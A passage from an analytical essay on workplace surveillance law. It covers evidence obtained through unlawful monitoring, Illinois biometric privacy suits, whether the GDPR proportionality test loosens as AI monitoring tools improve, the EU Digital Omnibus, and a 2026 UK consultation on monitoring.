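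Some cases are shorter, such as Budapest Bank, which took the Hungarian authority about a year at most. But the bank itself had admitted the high risk, and the authority had only one national bank to investigate.

### Using unlawful evidence to dismiss someone

The insurer breaks data protection law if it never tells its staff about the leak software. If the software then catches a claims manager selling customer addresses, the insurer may still be able to use the evidence to dismiss her.

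Germany's Federal Labour Court held on 29 June 2023 (2 AZR 296/22) that judges must in principle consider footage from an open camera when it shows deliberate misconduct, even if the surveillance did not fully comply with data protection law. A foundry had accused an employee of coming to the site for an extra shift, leaving before it began and taking the pay. After an anonymous tip, the employer looked at footage from a signposted camera at the gate. The employee objected that the company had kept the footage for too long and was not allowed to use it. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

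The keylogger judgment of 2017 reached the opposite result, but the two are compatible. The foundry filmed people walking through a gate, under a sign, while the IT company recorded everything its developer typed, though it had no suspicion against him. The court therefore left room to exclude evidence after a serious violation of fundamental rights, but a less serious breach of data protection law no longer protects someone who has deliberately cheated.

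Until late 2023, French courts refused evidence obtained by underhand means such as secret recording. The full bench of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and labour cases, changed this on 22 December 2023 (no. 20-20.648), in a case where an employer had secretly recorded conversations with an employee and used them to dismiss him. The court held that a judge may admit such evidence if it is indispensable for proving the case and the intrusion is strictly proportionate to that aim.

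This applies the necessity step again at the end of the process, and an employer can lose on it. On 8 March 2023 (no. 21-17.802) the same court's labour chamber had ruled on unlawful video footage of a nail technician accused of stealing from her employer. The employer said an audit had already revealed irregularities in the takings but did not produce it. Because the employer had this other evidence, the court found that the footage was not indispensable and refused it. This is a slightly odd incentive, because an employer that has prepared its case properly may have more trouble using secret recordings than one that has nothing else.

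In *NTH Haustechnik*, decided on 18 June 2026, the CJEU held that the GDPR does not require courts to exclude evidence just because a party obtained it unlawfully. A German employer was suing a former employee for damages, who had allegedly sold company property online (Heuking, *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings*, 2026). The employer had obtained its information through his private eBay account (Digital Watch, *EU court weighs GDPR and digital evidence in employment dispute*). According to datenrecht.ch, the court reasoned that a judge who weighs evidence is fulfilling a legal obligation, which is one of the six grounds in Article 6. The judge must still respect data minimisation (E+H, *Obtained in Breach of Data Protection Law*), so a court might admit two relevant messages and leave out the rest of the mailbox.

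National law can presumably still exclude evidence on its own grounds, so the German keylogger rule, which rests on the constitutional right to privacy, should survive. Practice will continue to differ between countries. Werderitsch (2026) explains in *Beweisverwertungsverbote im Lichte der DSGVO* that the prevailing view in Austria treats the lawfulness of gathering evidence and its admissibility as entirely separate questions, so unlawfully gathered evidence can still be admissible.

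The argument for admitting such evidence is that the claims manager did sell the addresses, and a court that ignores this reaches a result everyone knows to be wrong. The employer gets no "amnesty", as Chambers puts it, because it can still face a fine or a claim for damages. But with one sanction for every few hundred complaints and awards of €200, the risk of losing the dismissal case may be the only consequence an employer takes seriously. Germany's rule of excluding evidence only after grave intrusions seems a reasonable compromise, but it gives employers little reason to worry about moderate ones.

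### Illinois lets workers sue

In the US state of Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 contains no proportionality test, so an employer need not show that cards would be inadequate. The employer must tell workers in writing that it is collecting their fingerprints or face geometry, why, and for how long, and must get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. Because the employer may make the release a condition of the job, a worker who refuses to use a fingerprint clock can lose her position, whereas in France or Spain she could expect the regulator to forbid the clock.

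Illinois gives a worker the right to sue without waiting for a regulator. A company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and a worker who wins can recover her lawyer's fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that she doesn't have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. K GmbH's employee, by contrast, had to show damage, which came to €200.

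These sums grow quickly in a class action. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated the Act 45,600 times by scanning truck drivers' fingerprints at its yards, and the court entered a judgment of $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and the company settled for $75 million, or roughly $1,600 a driver before legal fees. Amazon's French fine came to about €550 a worker, but it went to the state rather than to the workers.

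The Illinois law has gone too far at times. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion, with up to 9,500 employees affected. The legislature amended the Act in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind. A factory with 300 workers that carelessly fails to collect release forms would now owe around $300,000, still fifteen times the maximum fine under the CNIL's simplified procedure.

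An employer can avoid that bill with a well-drafted form, however, and keep using the clock. The Illinois law is effective at punishing companies that skip the paperwork but does nothing about companies that take fingerprints for no good reason. A European regulator can order the clock's removal but may never learn that the clock exists. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting workers sue for a fixed sum when monitoring is unnecessary. That would be harder to operate than the Illinois rule, since anyone can check whether a form is signed, while necessity is open to argument and an employer might have to pay for an honest mistake. The Illinois Act also covers only biometric data, so it would not give the insurer's staff a claim over software that reads their emails and counts their file copies.

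## Does the test weaken as AI improves?

Some critics of data protection law expect the proportionality test to approve more monitoring as AI improves, because a better system helps the employer at every step of the test. They seem to be right about systems that search large amounts of data for something people could not find by hand. Their argument is less convincing for fingerprint clocks, because regulators have become stricter while the readers have improved.

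### The argument for drift

The argument has five premises of unequal strength. The least important is that better systems pass the suitability step more easily, because suitability requires so little that most systems already pass. Accuracy matters more later in the test, where errors can weaken the employer's case, as they did for Budapest Bank's emotion software. The regulator could not raise that objection against an employer whose software was accurate.

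Much more depends on the necessity step, where each improvement in the employer's system raises the standard that an alternative has to meet. Spot checks of outgoing email may work as well as a keyword filter that misses most leaks, but not as well as software that can interpret every message. An employer with that software can therefore reject spot checks, even though they are no less effective than before.

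AI also makes more ambitious aims credible. Ten years ago, no system could catch every leak on the day it happened, so a regulator could have told a company with that aim that it was unrealistic. If software can now come close, the company can adopt that aim, and only continuous analysis will achieve it.

Regulators also tend to judge harms one system at a time. A call centre might use one program to rate calls, another to check log-ins and a third to predict who will resign. Each may add only a little to the pressure on staff, and a court that examines them separately, as the Conseil d'État did with Amazon's indicators, may accept all three. The balancing test also considers what workers can reasonably expect, and someone already monitored by two such programs would struggle to argue that the third was unexpected.

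The last premise is that safeguards lead regulators to set conditions on monitoring they would otherwise refuse. An employer close to losing can offer a second reviewer, shorter data storage or a better notice to workers. Regulators have reason to accept, because an order to improve a system is easier to defend in court than a ban. The Italian data protection authority, for example, attached conditions to Foodinho's rider score but did not forbid it. AI also makes safeguards easier to provide, since software can blur faces or delete unflagged messages automatically. Each of these safeguards benefits workers, but the monitoring goes ahead.

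Scholars have defended parts of this argument. In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2025) write that gaps in the GDPR let organisations monitor workers while complying with it. They take this point from earlier legal work, while their own study, of 200 Reddit posts and ten interviews, is about how workers experience monitoring. Molè and Mangan's criticism of the *Gramaxo* judgment is closer to the premise about necessity, because they think courts accept some technologies as necessary and then stop questioning them. Aloisi and De Stefano's complaint that a lawful system can still set unreasonable targets supports the premise about separate harms.

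Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, have more confidence in legal limits. They reviewed 120 sources from a security perspective, and they defend monitoring aimed at insiders who misuse their access to a company's systems. They argue that employers who go beyond this can break the law, and note that in most of their examples the organisation changed course. One example is Barclays, whose software at first gave managers anonymous figures on how long staff worked at their desks and later let them track individuals. The Barclays case is rather weak evidence against drift, because the company faced only a possible fine and its software became more intrusive after it was introduced. The review also leaves out most of the national workplace laws in the EU.

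### Two leak detectors

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 workers, and 50 of them leak customer data. It can buy an older detector that flags 95% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of honest workers, or a newer one that flags 99% of leakers and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest workers. Because there are 199 honest workers for every leaker, the percentage of honest workers wrongly flagged matters far more than the percentage of leakers caught.

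The insurer could also limit either detector to the people who can export customer records. Suppose 1,000 people can, including 45 of the 50 leakers.

| Detector | Workers analysed | Leakers flagged | Honest workers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10,000 | 48 | 498 | 9% |
| Newer | 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Older, export rights only | 1,000 | 43 | 48 | 47% |
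| Newer, export rights only | 1,000 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Both detectors have the same lawful aim of protecting customer data. The problem is present if the insurer has evidence of leaks. It might know of three leaks without knowing there are 50 leakers. Both detectors are also suitable, because they find people the insurer would otherwise miss.

The results differ at the necessity step. Suppose the insurer's investigators have time to look into 100 flags. If they use the older detector on everyone, about nine of those flags will be leakers. Suppose the insurer could instead block large exports of customer records and question anyone who tried to make one, and that this would catch 40 leakers. The simpler measure is then clearly better, so the older detector fails this step. Gelman and colleagues describe the same problem from the security side, warning that excessive alerts can hide the real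 threats.

The newer detector produces only about 100 flags. The investigators can check all of them and find nearly all 50 leakers, so blocking exports no longer looks equally effective. As in the drift argument, the insurer still analyses the same 10,000 people in the same way, but the result of the test changes because the software makes fewer mistakes.

However, the newer detector also improves a less intrusive alternative. If the insurer uses it only on the 1,000 people with export rights, it still finds 45 leakers and wrongly flags five people. Extending it to everyone else would catch five more leakers, but would also mean analysing another 9,000 workers and wrongly flagging 45 of them. A literal reading of "just as effectively" would still favour the larger system. On the more flexible reading that the tennis judgment suggests, a regulator could fairly say that the limited version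 serves the insurer's interest well enough. The regulator would not have to speculate about whether the limited version works, because the insurer would be using the same product.

The older detector does badly at the balancing step because eleven of every twelve people it flags are innocent. The newer one does better in a single run. But if the insurer runs it every month and the errors are independent, it will flag about 580 honest workers at least once in a year, and only about 8% of the people it flags that year will be leakers. That is no better than a single run of the older detector. Errors are probably not independent, since someone who often works late may look suspicious every month. In that case, the detector would flag fewer honest workers over the year, but it would flag the same ones repeatedly.

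The result also depends on how common leaking is. With five leakers among the 10,000, only 9% of the newer detector's flags would be correct. A supplier can truthfully advertise "99% sensitivity" in both cases, so the insurer should estimate the number of leakers in its impact assessment and give the source of the estimate.

The older detector would probably fail the test, while the newer one would have a good chance of passing if the insurer limited it to people with export rights and treated a flag as a reason to look further. Some of this change is desirable, because the test should reflect the difference between 498 wrongly suspected people and 50. The change becomes a problem when regulators count the reduction in errors but forget that the software still analyses every honest worker.

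### Why better AI does not always win

Better analysis can also be more intrusive, and balancing should take account of that. A supplier that wants to flag 99% of leakers instead of 95% may have to use more data. Gelman and colleagues recommend tuning detection tools to psychological and behavioural indicators, and the research they review links deliberate insider threats to resentment towards the employer and financial hardship. Software that identifies employees who are resentful and short of money may well find more leakers, but it also reveals much more about thousands of people who have leaked nothing. The insurer might therefore lose its case even if its software became a few percentage points more accurate.

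This objection is weaker if the supplier improves the model without adding data. A regulator would then see the same file logs and fewer mistakes. But a better model may infer more from those logs, such as which workers are looking for another job. Regulators who only check which data an employer collects would miss this, so they also need to ask what the software infers.

Workers also react to accurate monitoring. In a study of London bus drivers that Sum and colleagues cite, drivers changed their behaviour to avoid flags and to beat their own earlier scores. Fewer false alarms would reduce the pressure to avoid flags, but not necessarily the pressure to beat earlier scores.

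Biometric clocks are the best counterexample to the drift argument. Spain and France once accepted them but later turned against them, and Türkiye's regulator issued its general decision against them this year. If accuracy decided these cases, regulators should have become more accepting. Mondaq (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Spain's regulator also fined one company for unlawful use of biometric data and the football club FC Barcelona for using face and voice biometrics without an impact assessment. The Barcelona fine is limited evidence because it punished the missing assessment, whether or not the club needed the technology.

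With biometric clocks, regulators could rely on a cheap substitute and on Article 9, neither of which helps them much against a leak detector. The history of those clocks therefore shows that better technology need not lead to approval, but it is weak evidence about software with no known cheap substitute.

A third objection is that AI can create less intrusive alternatives. A small model could run on the worker's own laptop, stop an email that contains customer records, and ask whether she meant to send it. The employer would receive nothing unless she went ahead. This might prevent most careless leaks. Gelman and colleagues cite research in which careless or untrained insiders are the largest group. Once such a product works, an employer that keeps a central database of everyone's messages has to explain why it needs one.

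But on-device processing can also help the employer. The Spanish police won approval for their biometric entry system partly because each person kept their own template. Like other safeguards, a design that protects workers' data better can turn a probable refusal into an approval. Someone also has to tell the regulator that a local version exists. Suppliers that sell dashboards to managers have little reason to develop one, and an employer writing its own assessment may not look hard for one.

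### What the decisions show

The table lists the main decisions on monitoring systems by technology. A dash means that there is no reported ruling on appeal.

| Technology | Case | Deciding step | First outcome | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint clock | Dutch company, 2020 | Necessity | Fine | – |
| Face and fingerprint clocks | Serco, UK, 2024 | Necessity | Order to stop | – |
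| Face recognition clock | Five Italian companies, 2024 | Legal basis | Fines | – |
| Biometric clocks in general | Türkiye, 2026 | Necessity and balancing | Prohibited | – |
| Face recognition at entrances | Transcontinental, Quebec, 2024 | Necessity | Order to stop | – |
| Biometric entry to a police site | Guardia Civil, Spain, 2025 | Necessity | Approved | – |
| Voice prints for log-in | Telus, Canada, 2007 | Necessity | Allowed | Upheld |
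| Emotion analysis of calls | Budapest Bank, Hungary, 2022 | Balancing | Fine and order to stop | Upheld |
| Reading messages | *Bărbulescu*, 2017 | Balancing | No violation | Violation |
| Hidden cameras | *López Ribalda*, 2019 | Balancing | Violation | No violation |
| GPS in a company car | *Gramaxo*, 2022 | Balancing | No violation | – |
| Phone records | *Guyvan*, 2025 | National courts applied no test | Violation | – |
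| Keylogger | German IT company, 2017 | Balancing (no prior suspicion) | For the worker | Upheld |
| Screenshots and inactivity logs | French property company, 2024 | Suitability and balancing | Fine | – |
| Warehouse scanners | Amazon, France, 2023 | Necessity and balancing | €32 million fine | Measurement allowed, €15 million fine mostly for storage |
| Warehouse scanners | Amazon, Germany, 2020 | Balancing | Ban | Overturned, further appeal open |
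| Courier tracking | Deliveroo, Italy, 2021 | Necessity (data minimisation) | Fine | – |
| Rider score | Foodinho, Italy, 2021 | Automated decisions | Fine | Annulled as too high, then sent back |
| Rider score and face checks | Foodinho, Italy, 2024 | Automated decisions and legal basis | Fine | – |
| Fraud detection | Uber, Netherlands, 2021 | Automated decisions | For Uber | For the drivers |
| Personnel software test | K GmbH, Germany | Necessity | For the employer | €200 for the employee |

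Biometric clocks were rejected every time, while Amazon's productivity measurement has so far survived in both France and Germany. The two French productivity cases fit the drift argument fairly well, since the court accepted Amazon's fairly reliable measurements, and the property company, which lost, had unreliable ones. But the screenshots and constant filming also counted against the property company, so accuracy was far from the only difference. No court in the table compared an old version of a system with a better one, which would be the clearest evidence for or against drift.

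The table also gives a distorted picture of how the test works. Regulators mostly publish decisions about employers that have broken the law, so approvals are probably much more common than the table suggests. Most approvals happen inside companies, when an employer finishes its own assessment and switches the system on. The table also omits employers that dropped a plan after reading the law or talking to their data protection officer. The missing approvals make the test look stricter than it is, and the missing abandoned plans make it look more lenient. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so published cases can't provide a reliable approval rate.

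Some cases also surface only by chance. The clothing chain H&M kept notes on the health, holidays and family problems of employees in Nuremberg. According to Gelman and colleagues, the extent of this emerged only after data on a network drive accidentally became visible, and a German authority fined the company €35.3 million. An employer with better computer security might never have been caught. Complaints do not always lead to investigations, either. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that the British regulator had been threatened with legal action over accusations that it had ignored thousands of complaints.

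### How common is monitoring?

Surveys avoid some of this bias because they also reach employers that no regulator has investigated. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on monitoring technologies, cites a 2025 survey of British managers in which one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity. In 2023 research for the ICO, the figure was one in five employers. These were separate surveys, so some of the increase may come from differences in whom they asked and how.

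Other estimates since the pandemic range from 20% to 85%. The government attributes this range to differences in definitions, technologies, sectors and awareness. A survey that counts door badges will find monitoring almost everywhere, while one about keystroke logging will not. Workers may also not know that they are monitored. Among people in the ICO's research who suspected monitoring at their workplace, 40% thought it covered timekeeping and access, and 25% thought it covered work emails and messages.

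British employers have been subject to the proportionality test throughout this period, so the figures suggest that the test has not stopped monitoring from spreading. It may still have slowed the spread or led employers to choose milder products. Finding out would require a survey asking employers which systems they had rejected or changed because of an assessment, and they might exaggerate their caution.

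Comparing countries is also difficult. The OECD's 2025 employer survey covered countries inside and outside the EU, but if European companies monitor less than American ones, the cause could be the GDPR, stronger unions, different industries or different habits among managers. A better comparison would follow the same kind of company in one country before and after a regulator changed its position, as Spain's did with its 2023 guide on biometric clocks.

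### The EU's Digital Omnibus

New legislation could change the test faster than better software does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It did not carry out a comprehensive impact assessment first, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

The proposal on biometric verification would add an exception to Article 9, allowing the use of biometric data to confirm someone's identity if the data, or the means of checking them, remain under that person's sole control. A badge that holds the only copy of a worker's fingerprint template would seem to qualify. The employer would still have to pass the necessity step, so a regulator could object that a plastic card records working hours well enough. The exception would help employers more with secure doors,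 where they have better reasons for using biometrics. But regulators have often relied on Article 9 and necessity together, and where the exception applied they would lose the Article 9 argument, which is harder for employers to answer.

The Commission wanted to change Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would have settled in advance whether Foodinho needed software to allocate shifts, a question the Italian authority never asked. It would also have removed the comparison with a less intrusive alternative, which gives the word "necessary" most of its meaning.

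The member states seem to have resisted this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed that their first compromise text, from February 2026, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 and a new definition of personal data. A narrower definition could have put some monitoring outside the GDPR, for example if an employer replaced names with codes. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi still sees dangers in what remains.

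The Commission also proposed to let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and to relax Article 9 for sensitive data that turn up incidentally in AI training. The second change could matter a good deal to employers. A leak detector trained on staff emails will process messages about illnesses, pregnancies and union meetings, and Article 9 is currently an obstacle to such training. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) supported both changes and regretted that member states had followed data protection regulators' advice to delete part of the proposal.

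The position that the member states agreed on 21 October keeps the current definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it adds safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models. It also clarifies the legal ground for AI training. The member states have apparently dropped the changes that would have weakened the test most, but accepted, with conditions, the two that would weaken Article 9. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, thinks the position makes most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection.

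None of this is law yet. The EU institutions can start negotiating only when the European Parliament has a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks have paused because of a split within the EPP, its largest group. The confederation regrets the delay, and the Nordic business organisations have proposed seven amendments to strengthen the simplification. The separate changes to the AI Act passed much more easily. The Parliament approved them in June 2026, and the member states gave final approval that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

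### Britain considers a code of practice

The UK is deciding whether to add its own rules on workplace monitoring. Its consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and covers England, Wales and Scotland. It sets out eight principles for employers, one of which is necessity, proportionality and privacy. The government sensibly suggests that an employer that wants to understand overall productivity trends would probably need only aggregated or anonymous data, not records on individuals.

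Elsewhere, though, the same paper lists "choosing the least intrusive methods available" among good practices that are "not mandatory". It adds that some of these may be legally required in particular circumstances. The wording still understates the law as the ICO applied it to Serco's biometric clocks, and an employer that read only the consultation paper could easily conclude that the necessity step is optional. If guidance repeated the wording, it could weaken the test without any change in the law.

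The paper offers three options without a settled preference, and leaves open the possibility of doing nothing. Under the first option, the government would issue a statutory code of practice. A breach of the code would not by itself give workers a claim. But if a worker won an existing claim, such as unfair dismissal, and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could increase her compensation by up to 25%. A worker who was closely monitored but kept her job would get nothing, and many platform workers cannot claim unfair dismissal.

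The second option is a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring. This would best answer the drift argument, because representatives could question how the employer words its aim and would know which other systems already monitor the same people. But the duty would not require agreement, and the paper suggests that tribunals could penalize an employer for skipping the procedure but still allow the technology. The government also points out that monitoring often arrives through pilots and updates, so it may be unclear when an employer has to consult. A company could introduce a modest system and extend it several times without ever reaching the threshold for consultation.

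The third option is guidance without legal force. The paper concedes that this may not change much where employers already fall short of current expectations.

Unions want the second option, which the governing Labour Party had promised. *Make Work Pay*, a response from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, quotes the party's commitment that proposals for surveillance technology would "at a minimum" be subject to consultation and negotiation. It also cites a survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, more than 70% of whom had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is from 2020 and covers only union members, so it cannot represent British workers today. The Communication Workers Union argues that monitoring increases stress and sickness absence and costs employers money, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government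 consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026).

Employers' advisers worry more about complexity. In *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026) ask whether the proposals would bring meaningful clarity or just more rules. The BRC, the retailers' association, reports in *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation* that the government originally planned to present the code of practice as its lead proposal.

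The debate was still open on 3 December 2026, when Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, described growing fears that employers are too quick to use technology to extract personal information about staff. A code of practice currently seems the most likely outcome, or else guidance alone. The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and a duty to negotiate over each new monitoring system would slow employers down.
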